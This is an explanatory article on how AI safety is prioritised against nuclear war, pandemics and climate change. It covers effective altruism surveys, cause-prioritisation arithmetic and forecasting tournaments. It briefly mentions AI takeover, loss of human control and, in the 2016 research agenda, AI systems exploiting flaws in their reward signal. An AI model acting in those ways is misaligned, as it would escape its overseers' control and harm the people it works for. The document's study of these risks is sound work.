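# How AI safety is ranked against other long-term priorities: opinion, criticism, money and research effort

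## What does it mean to rank AI safety against other long-term priorities?

AI safety is technical research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control. Some philanthropists, researchers and campaigners consider it among the most important things anyone can work on, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Some critics think another danger is larger or easier to reduce. Others would rather see the attention go to AI ethics, meaning research and advocacy on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

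### Effective altruism and longtermism

The practice of ranking problems against one another owes much to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, traces the name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. The paper defines effective altruism as both an intellectual project, working out how to get the most good from a given unit of resources, and a practical one, acting on the answer. As a first approximation, "good" means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition doesn't mention AI or the far future, and the movement's members also pay for malaria nets and campaign against cages for hens.

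Effective altruists compare cause areas, the broad problems that donors and workers choose among, such as AI safety or global health. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *Cause Selection* describes the choice of cause areas as the most important one a philanthropist makes. But most donors pick a cause because it is familiar, touched their family or was in the news, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025).

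Many people who put AI first also accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a main moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, have in mind thousands or even millions of years, whereas ordinary appeals to think long-term concern decades or perhaps a century. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version, on which far-future effects matter more than anything else about what we do now. Thornley's *Summary* goes through their arithmetic. They take the expected number of future lives to be at least 10^24, and estimate that $250 billion spent on stronger healthcare systems would cut the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. Together, these figures imply that each $100 would buy around 200 million extra lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for the best charities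 that help people now.

The result depends on the first number being huge, and on a willingness to stake large sums on tiny changes in probability. Greaves and MacAskill themselves treat the charge of fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to their view. Someone who rejects the arithmetic can still rank extinction risks high, since a catastrophe this century would kill people alive today.

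### The dangers that compete with AI

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field its central term, "existential risk". This is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. There is no agreed threshold for how much harm qualifies as a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population.

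Whether people are ranking global catastrophes or extinction risks can change the order, even before anyone estimates anything. One team of climate modellers estimates that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Another team expects much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors badly placed to deal with the next threat. So nuclear war belongs near the top of a list of global catastrophes but some way down a list of extinction risks.

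Climate change gets similar treatment. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose 2020 book *The Precipice* estimates several such risks, concludes that warming is very unlikely to cause extinction directly, and MacAskill agrees. Luke Kemp and colleagues respond that researchers have hardly studied the worst cases, and that warming may make other dangers worse.

Concern about pandemics is mainly about engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing a plausible way for a natural disease to be the main cause of human extinction. Estimates for engineered pandemics vary widely. Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century, while two other specialists call full extinction from a biological weapon extremely unlikely, though they do not rule it out.

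The two remaining priorities, resilience and the quality of the future if humanity survives, are not hazards. Resilience is the capacity to withstand and recover from disasters, whatever their cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that copes well with pandemics, wars and environmental damage will also have more resources, coordination and foresight when something worse happens. The quality of the future can matter even to people who see little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future people. Some of them think we should make lives good but have no reason to create more of them, and others expect the long-run future to be bad on balance. This priority is hard to separate from AI safety, and the same grant could count towards either, because Greaves and MacAskill's main example of improving the future, as Thornley reports it, is making sure that a superintelligent AI has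 the right values.

### How AI came onto the list

In 2002, Bostrom listed sudden ways humanity could die out, in rough order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. He ranked it below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down, and just above an engineered virus. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

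AI safety became a research field in the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces its roots to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about AI as an existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned these philosophical worries into an agenda for engineers. The 2016 paper's topics included AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward signal and the difficulty of supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

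In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that the funder Open Philanthropy would make these risks a major priority and commit more senior staff time to them than to any other area that year. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and saw "much room for debate" in the decision. By 2020, AI was at the top of Ord's list. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6, with AI that does not share human goals accounting for most of that, at 1 in 10.

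The comparison reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of these. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and specialists in climate and nuclear weapons. No leader of Meta had signed when the statement was published. The word "alongside" does not specify an order, so someone who ranks AI third, behind pandemics and nuclear war, could sign sincerely.

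### Four measures of priority

It helps to separate four things that are easily confused: how probable people think a danger is, how worried they are about it, where they rank it for action, and what is actually spent on it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which is a claim about the size of the danger, while the statement itself is about what the world should act on. The release also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, which is closer to a measure of fear.

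How much people worry about a problem can differ from how highly it ranks for action. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 46% were concerned or very concerned about AI. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, by 80,000 Hours, compares these answers with the priorities of the organisation, which advises people on careers that do good. 80,000 Hours ranked AI first and catastrophic pandemics second for action, while the public worried more about several other threats. It did not find this surprising, because its ranking gives weight to neglectedness, or how little is already being spent on a problem relative to its size, and a poll about worry does not. YouGov also did not ask how likely each threat was.

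Karnofsky's announcement also shows that a risk can rank high without being thought likely. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a globally catastrophic AI accident was not highly likely overall. The subject still got the most senior staff time because the stakes were so large and so few people were working on it.

Surveys also differ in what people are asked to compare. A threat ranking shows where people place AI among other dangers. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind, or how much it decides votes, when people weigh it against all other issues, including prices and healthcare. A voter can rank AI high among threats without considering it when voting.

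Spending is the only one of the four that leaves financial records, and it need not follow the others. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on factory farming, but that ratio wasn't set by asking people which matters more. Spending figures also bear on the charge of crowding out, which means that growth in one cause leaves another with less than it would otherwise have had. A growing AI budget is not enough to establish this, because the other causes may have grown too. Work is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount.

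### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists get from probability to priority with a framework of three factors. Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it a quantitative form:

- Scale is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability (80,000 Hours says "solvability") is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
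- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that an extra dollar brings about.

Written as a product, the middle units cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The third ratio accounts for the size of the existing budget. An extra million dollars is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year and a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion.

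In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. Its staff are reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if it leads by four points, a hundredfold difference, but they treat a lead of three points or less as a close call. Some scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, but the staff do not believe the difference is that large.

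### A worked example

Suppose two risks are equally tractable and could cause equally bad catastrophes. Risk A has a 3% chance of causing one, and the world already spends $1 billion a year on preventing it. Risk B has a 0.5% chance and gets $100 million a year.

Now add diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt, in a series on how to prioritise research, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of the budget then achieves about as much as the last one, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1 divided by what people already spend. The comparison comes down to dividing risk by spending:

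| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 3% | 0.5% |
| Yearly spending | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Percentage points of risk per $1 million spent | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The next dollar is better spent on the smaller risk, by a factor of about 1.7. Calculating how much risk a million dollars removes also requires a value for tractability, which the figures in the last row don't include. If doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the risk, an extra million dollars would lower A by about 0.0004 percentage points and B by about 0.0007.

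This does not mean that B should get more money than A in total. Once spending on B reaches about $167 million, the two are equally good uses of the next dollar, and new money should then be split between them, with six dollars for A to every one for B. "Top priority" may mean the cause that deserves the largest budget, which on these numbers is A, or the cause that deserves the next grant, which is B, so two people who name different top priorities can both be right. The post *formalizing the cause prioritization framework* makes a similar point about AI, which might have been the best use of a marginal dollar in 2013 but no longer the best after OpenAI's funding arrived. Any claim about the best cause should therefore include the qualifier "given current funding levels".

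The result rests on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky.

The comparison assumes equal tractability for simplicity. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies within limits for most problems, but a hundredfold range is still far larger than B's 1.7-fold lead. If doubling the budget for A solved twice as large a share of the problem as doubling the budget for B, A would come out ahead.

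Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess for a problem nobody understands, but a poor one when the costs are known. Increasing the budget of a campaign to vaccinate the world from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for it. The formula also assumes that extra money helps. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that people trying to do good in this field could easily do harm, for instance by stirring up alarm that leads to bad regulation.

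Rankings also depend on what counts as spending. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort and tries to correct for indirect effort under tractability. For engineered pandemics, indirect effort would include much ordinary public health work, and for AI it might include the money companies spend on making their products reliable. How broadly a problem is defined matters too. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health" because it is a well-chosen part of global health.

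The example also treats the catastrophes as equally bad and unconnected. If A were extinction and B a disaster from which humanity recovers, a longtermist would give A far more weight. If B made A more likely, as a nuclear war might by weakening the response to a later threat, work on B would reduce the risk of both.

Finally, the ranking depends on the probabilities. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that estimates of unprecedented events rely mainly on subjective judgement, and Ord claims only that the figures in *The Precipice* are of the right order of magnitude. In the example, raising the chance of A from 3% to 5% eliminates B's lead.

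## How do people in effective altruism rank AI safety?

People in effective altruism rate AI risks about as highly as global health and poverty, and above every other cause. The main evidence is the Effective Altruism Survey. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the survey, which is open to anyone who identifies with the movement, even loosely. About 1,850 people rated causes in the latest wave, which opened in December 2024.

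### The 2024 ratings

Respondents judged each cause separately, by how high a priority it should be when the movement allocates its resources. They had five options, which have barely changed over the years and which Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* gives in full:

1. no resources at all
2. not a priority, but some resources
3. significant resources, but less than the top priorities
4. a near-top priority
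5. the top priority

In 2024 the answers for five of the causes were as follows.

| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

The groups in the middle column overlap. The first four figures alone add up to 101%, so some people must have given the top rating to more than one cause. In 2019, about one in six of those who named a top priority named several. On average, AI and global health both scored just below "near-top priority".

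Biosecurity has a higher average rating than animal welfare, although fewer people put it first. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* points out that opinion on animal welfare is more spread out, with many top ratings and many low ones. Opinion on climate change is even more divided, with 35% calling it a top or near-top priority and 38% saying they would give it only some resources or none.

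These ratings are now two years old, which is a long time in AI. *Effective Altruism Survey*, an index of the published results, goes back to 2014 and lists nothing after the 2024 survey, whose cause ratings were published only in December 2025. The survey team planned another full survey for 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### How AI caught up with global health

In 2015 global health, which the survey then called global poverty, was clearly ahead of every other cause. AI has climbed fairly steadily since then by average rating, but less steadily by top ratings alone, where it was second in 2018 and fell behind climate change in 2019. In 2020 global health still had a significantly higher average rating than any other cause, with AI and cause prioritisation research roughly tied for second. By 2022 AI and biosecurity were close to global health, and by 2024 AI had drawn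 level with it.

AI's ratings have risen over the long term, while those of most other causes rose and then fell. Climate change and mental health had their lowest average ratings on record in 2024, and only AI and animal welfare have gained since 2022. The survey team puts the general peak in 2020 and suggests the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the state of the movement's funding as causes. The war can't explain a peak in 2020, since the full-scale invasion came in 2022, and the team's own write-up of the 2022 survey reported that nuclear security's rating rose between 2020 and 2022.

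It is harder to tell whether people changed their minds or different people answered. Each survey uses a new sample, and the number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to 1,850 in 2024. When climate change overtook AI in 2019, Rethink Charity could not tell whether longtime members had changed their views, newcomers had brought different ones, or the sample happened to differ.

The ranking also depends on how the question is asked. In 2019 global poverty got more top ratings than any other single cause. But when the same respondents had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic risks, more than chose any other area. Supporters of that area had split their top ratings among AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other risks. Of those who had given AI the top rating, 85% chose the long-term future, as did 46% of those who had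 given climate change the top rating.

### Dividing a budget

Respondents can rate every cause as important, so the 2024 survey also asked them to divide the movement's resources among four categories. On average they gave 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to anything else. These figures add up to more than 100% because the survey team averaged each category over only the respondents who had filled it in. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100% in each category.

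None of these categories covers AI alone. The nearest figure comes from a smaller supplementary survey in the winter of 2023–24, with about 600 respondents, not all of whom answered every question. On average, they would give 29.7% of the budget to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risks, 18.7% to farmed animals and 16.0% to other existential risks, with the remainder going to wild animals and other causes. So although AI ties for the top of the ratings, it would get only about a quarter of the budget. These figures show how respondents would like the budget to be divided, which may differ from how grants are actually made.

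### Which beliefs go with putting AI first

Since 2022 the survey has asked respondents how much they agree with several statements of principle. Those who agreed more with the first four statements in this table tended to rate AI higher, as did those who disagreed more with the last. The figures are for 2022, and average agreement had barely changed by 2024.

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Disagreed |
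|---|---|---|
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most when doing good | 46% | 37% |
| I am comfortable supporting efforts with a low probability of success but a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I may then achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological entities | 27% | 43% |
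| The movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

In 2022, average agreement with the first four of these beliefs accounted for about 30% of the variation in how strongly people preferred longtermist causes to near-term ones, which is a lot for four survey items. Ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security were only weakly related to any of the beliefs. Someone who thinks effective altruists should listen to mainstream experts, and who doubts that the far future matters most, is about as likely as anyone else in the movement to support work on pandemics, but less likely to support work on AI.

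Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating rose while agreement with the first statement, about longtermism, fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The fall is so small that it's safest to treat support for longtermism as unchanged. This is evidence against a common explanation of AI's rise, that people first accept longtermism and then prioritize AI because of it. If that were the main reason, agreement with longtermism should have risen too.

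A likelier explanation is that more people came to think of AI as a danger in their own lifetimes. The 2022 survey opened on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But this is a guess about motives, and none of the statements was about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

### Is AI a longtermist cause at all?

A reader of the 2024 survey results asked why AI was counted as a longtermist cause. The reader argued that many people in the movement think AI could be dangerous within ten years, and that people can worry about that without caring about unborn generations.

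Forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive have made the question of how to rank AI safety more pressing. Before a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk, 59 attendees estimated when there would be an even chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033.

The authors replied that the 2024 report does not classify individual causes as longtermist or near-term. Earlier reports did because people who rated AI highly also tended to rate biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks highly, and "longtermist" was a convenient name for the cluster. The authors accept that people may favour these causes for other reasons, such as their attitude to uncertain evidence, but they think the link to longtermism is real. Respondents who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to the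 longtermist category, and less to the near-term ones. They were also more likely to agree that the long-term future matters most.

The first of these findings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who fears that AI will kill people now alive would naturally put the money there, since the alternatives would have suggested causes like malaria prevention and the welfare of caged hens. The second finding is better evidence because that statement is only about the far future. It shows that longtermists are more likely to rank AI high, but not that most people who rank AI high do so because they are longtermists.

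The 35% budget figure for "longtermist" causes is therefore a fair measure of support for work on catastrophic risks, but not of how many people accept longtermism as a philosophy.

### The engagement gap

Involvement in the movement predicted people's priorities better than any other characteristic in the 2024 analysis, including age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents rated their own involvement on a five-point scale, on which "mild" means having read a few articles or listened to some podcasts, and "high" means helping to lead a local group or working at an organisation aligned with effective altruism. The survey team counted the top two levels as highly engaged and the other three as less engaged.

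Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The highly engaged also rated AI, animal welfare and building the movement higher, while the less engaged rated global health and climate change higher. Gender made a smaller difference, though women and non-binary people rated climate change and mental health higher than men did.

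One explanation is that people change their minds as they learn more. In 2019, 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched. These results are what one would expect if people arrive caring about poverty and then meet arguments they hadn't heard before.

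But people who don't like the movement's direction can also leave or never get very involved, and surveys of the movement mostly miss those who have already left. In 2019, respondents who had lost interest over the previous year gave differing preferences about causes as the second most common reason. In a later survey, people dissatisfied with the movement often complained about its choice of causes, and 16% of them specifically mentioned too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism.

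The engagement scale may also produce some of the gap, because it treats a job at an effective altruist organisation as a sign of high engagement, and such jobs are increasingly in AI safety. A doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities, or an economist at a development agency, may be just as committed but be classed as less engaged. The 2024 data partly support this. Among less engaged respondents, 38% named giving as their main way of doing good, compared with 17% of the highly engaged, who were far more likely to work full time on a cause.

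All three explanations are probably partly true, and only following the same people over time could show how much each contributes. The survey team could trace fewer than a quarter of its 2022 respondents into 2024, and has used that group to study changes in political views. The group also leaves out people who stopped taking the survey, whose reasons matter most here.

### Who answers the survey

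Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are or what they are like, so the survey team can't check whether its sample is representative. In 2024, 69% of respondents were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, and their average age was 32. The team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to respond. Since those people rate AI safety lower, the published averages probably overstate how highly the wider movement ranks it.

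In another survey, by contrast, roughly 250 people who each spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI. About 35% disagreed that the shift towards longtermist causes had been positive, and 30% agreed.

The Effective Altruism Survey objected that its samples of active people were larger, with more than 500 staff of effective altruist organisations, and that AI and biosecurity came first among them. It also objected that the word "promising" was ambiguous and might favour causes that are still small. Its ranking is the more reliable of the two because its sample is larger and its question is clearer. Still, in both surveys a sizeable minority think the movement has gone too far towards AI, and this minority includes people who work in it.

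### What the movement's leaders want

For the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run or fund the movement's central organisations, Rethink Priorities asked 25 attendees how to divide resources over the next five years. Their answers continued the pattern among ordinary members.

| Group (2024) | Longtermist causes | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Less engaged respondents | 29.7% | 45.8% |
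| Highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Forum attendees | 45.2% | 22.6% |

The attendees gave near-term animal causes 23.8%, almost the same as survey respondents did. Leaders and members differ instead on how much to spend on people alive today. In a finer breakdown, the attendees gave 26.8% to AI safety, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farmed animals. Individual attendees' figures for AI safety ranged from about 5% to 45%.

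At the same forum a year earlier, the 38 people who answered a similar question wanted, on average, 47% of the movement's work to go towards reducing existential risk from AI. The two figures are hard to compare, so the drop may not mean that leaders had come to see AI as less important. The 2024 list of causes was longer and had separate entries for such things as building the movement, and the organisers had chosen the guests with branding and funding in mind. Rethink Priorities found that AI's share was about the same as in a similar survey in 2019, while global health and farmed animals had each gained roughly five percentage points.

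The standing objection to all leader surveys concerns how organisers choose their guests. After the 2019 event, critics noted that most respondents came from longtermist organisations in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that groups working on global poverty were largely missing. The organisers agreed that the event leaned towards longtermism. However, the leaders' priorities in 2019 matched those of the most engaged half of survey respondents fairly well, so their views were not confined to the leaders. The leaders' answers are also not fully independent of one another. In 2023, attendees rated how far their organisations ended up deferring to Coefficient Giving on priorities, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference).

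The most recent leader survey, taken before the February 2026 summit, covered priorities within existential risk. Respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the risk of AI itself taking over, and strongly towards spending more on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The lean against work on AI takeover came almost entirely from those who expected advanced AI after 2032. The respondents were gathering to discuss existential risk, so their answers don't show how leaders would weigh AI against malaria.

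### Singer's warning

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty and animals helped inspire effective altruism, has argued for years that existential risk should not be the movement's public face. In Animal Charity Evaluators' *ACE Interviews*, discussing his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer said that focusing exclusively on existential risk would limit the movement's appeal to "the tiniest of minorities". Singer argued that most people disregard very small risks and think little about the distant future, whereas animal suffering is happening now and can be shown on television. He also had doubts about the case for focusing on existential risk, because it is unclear how to weigh the loss of merely potential lives and because nobody yet had a strategy that clearly worked for many of these risks.

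In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), Singer said that work on the long-term future was important and should continue, but he objected to making it the public face of effective altruism. He drew a comparison with the animal movement, where people who join out of concern for cats and dogs often go on to work for farm animals. Similarly, he argued, people might join effective altruism out of concern about poverty, then hear the arguments about the long-term future, and so supply longtermists with more talent than a narrow movement could.

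The 2019 survey fits this account rather well, since far more people had switched away from global poverty than from any other cause. It doesn't show that fewer people would have joined if the movement had led with AI. Singer's point about abstraction also looks weaker than it did, because the example in the earlier interview was an asteroid strike with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and few people who worry about AI today think the risk is that small or remote.

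In a later column, *The Hinge of History*, Singer went further and argued that efforts to prevent extinction should favour measures that also help people now and in the near future. He thought that reducing poverty and educating people was about as likely to improve humanity's prospects as almost anything else. A reader who shared the column replied that poverty relief was extremely unlikely to reduce existential risk as much as work aimed directly at it. That seems right for AI, since it is hard to see how more schooling would make a particular system safer. Singer's advice makes more sense for someone who has no idea which risk to prepare for.

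Many of the movement's leaders would now prefer AI safety to have an identity separate from effective altruism. The forum attendees in 2024 mostly agreed that AI outreach should not depend on effective altruism's ideas, that top universities should have separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism, and that AI safety needs many more people from outside the movement. They were divided on whether to promote AI safety more than the movement's other ideas, and leaned slightly against it.

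## Do experts rate AI as a greater danger than nuclear war, pandemics or climate change?

For human extinction, experts mostly rate AI as the greater danger. In the largest forecasting tournament on such risks, both experienced forecasters and subject specialists gave AI a higher chance of ending humanity than nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. For catastrophes that most people would survive, the forecasters considered nuclear war a more likely cause than AI, but the specialists did not. These comparisons rarely include climate change, but a yearly survey of leaders in business, government and other fields does. Its respondents expect several environmental risks to be more severe than AI over the next ten years.

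### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues later published the results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, existential risk in general and other subjects.

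Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. The institute then put them into teams. Each team wrote up the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones, and members could revise their own forecasts during the discussion. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more if those predictions were accurate. The institute gave separate prizes for well-argued reasons.

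A catastrophe meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The institute's funders feared that open discussion of engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so the institute asked about them only in surveys before and after the tournament. Participants never debated those forecasts.

These are the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the results with the institute, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute itself, and the pathogen figures from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

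| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the medians gives a rough estimate that about one in six AI catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. Their written arguments help explain the difference. The forecasters argued that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to target the Arctic tundra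 or remote Pacific islands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, suggests that forecasters may have rated AI higher for extinction because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

The order also changes in the specialists' figures, where nuclear weapons come second for catastrophe and last for extinction. But those figures come from three separate groups, with about 30 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and seven biological-risk experts each judging their own subject. People who study a danger may well rate it higher than outsiders do. Williams reports that every group in the tournament placed biological risks last for both outcomes. The specialists' extinction medians don't match that description, but the pathogen figure comes from only seven people, so it is hard to conclude much from the difference. The superforecasters' ranking is safer to use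 because largely the same people judged all three risks.

The table has no row for climate change. The tournament included questions about warming and clean technology, but none about the chance that warming would kill a tenth of humanity.

### Where the forecasters would put the money

The institute also asked participants to divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

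Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe but would still have given the next dollar to AI. Hadshar suggests they may have seen AI as underfunded relative to the size of the risk, in which case it could merit the next grant without meriting the largest budget. They may also have favored AI because the money was for reducing existential risk, and they ranked AI as the largest existential risk.

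### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. AI progressed faster than either superforecasters or experts had expected. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance.

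Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risk. The check therefore doesn't establish whose figures for 2100 are more believable, but it is evidence against a low estimate of AI risk that depends on slow progress.

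It is less clear how many of the low estimates depended on expecting slow AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would follow. In a survey after the tournament, assuming that such AI would arrive by 2070 raised superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore raise both groups' estimates but leave most of the gap between them.

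### Who took part, and how the question was put

The expert sample probably leaned towards people who were already worried about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed through months of debate about existential risk may not be typical of their fields. The AI experts also may not have been experts in machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, did not notice anyone in the discussions with substantial machine learning expertise.

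Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, gives another reason for caution about the experts' 12% estimate for an AI catastrophe. The five AI experts who scored best had a median of only 3%. But five is a very small sample, and skill at predicting other people's answers may have little to do with skill at predicting events as far off as 2100.

Wording can greatly change estimates of risks this small. In a parallel survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of its employees expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Any effect on them would probably push the estimates for all the risks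 in the same direction, so the order of the risks is likely to be more reliable than the percentages.

### Later panels

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make monthly forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. Their answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depended heavily on how fast AI develops.

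| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The typical expert considers AI more dangerous than all other causes combined if progress is rapid. A share of 30% may or may not make AI the largest single danger, because the institute didn't ask about any other cause individually. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so the right-hand column deserves at least as much weight as the left. However, these are AI experts, with no special knowledge of how likely a nuclear war is.

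The wording of an early LEAP question meant that panellists were in effect predicting other people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the results as an ordinary forecast, then revised its account after readers objected.

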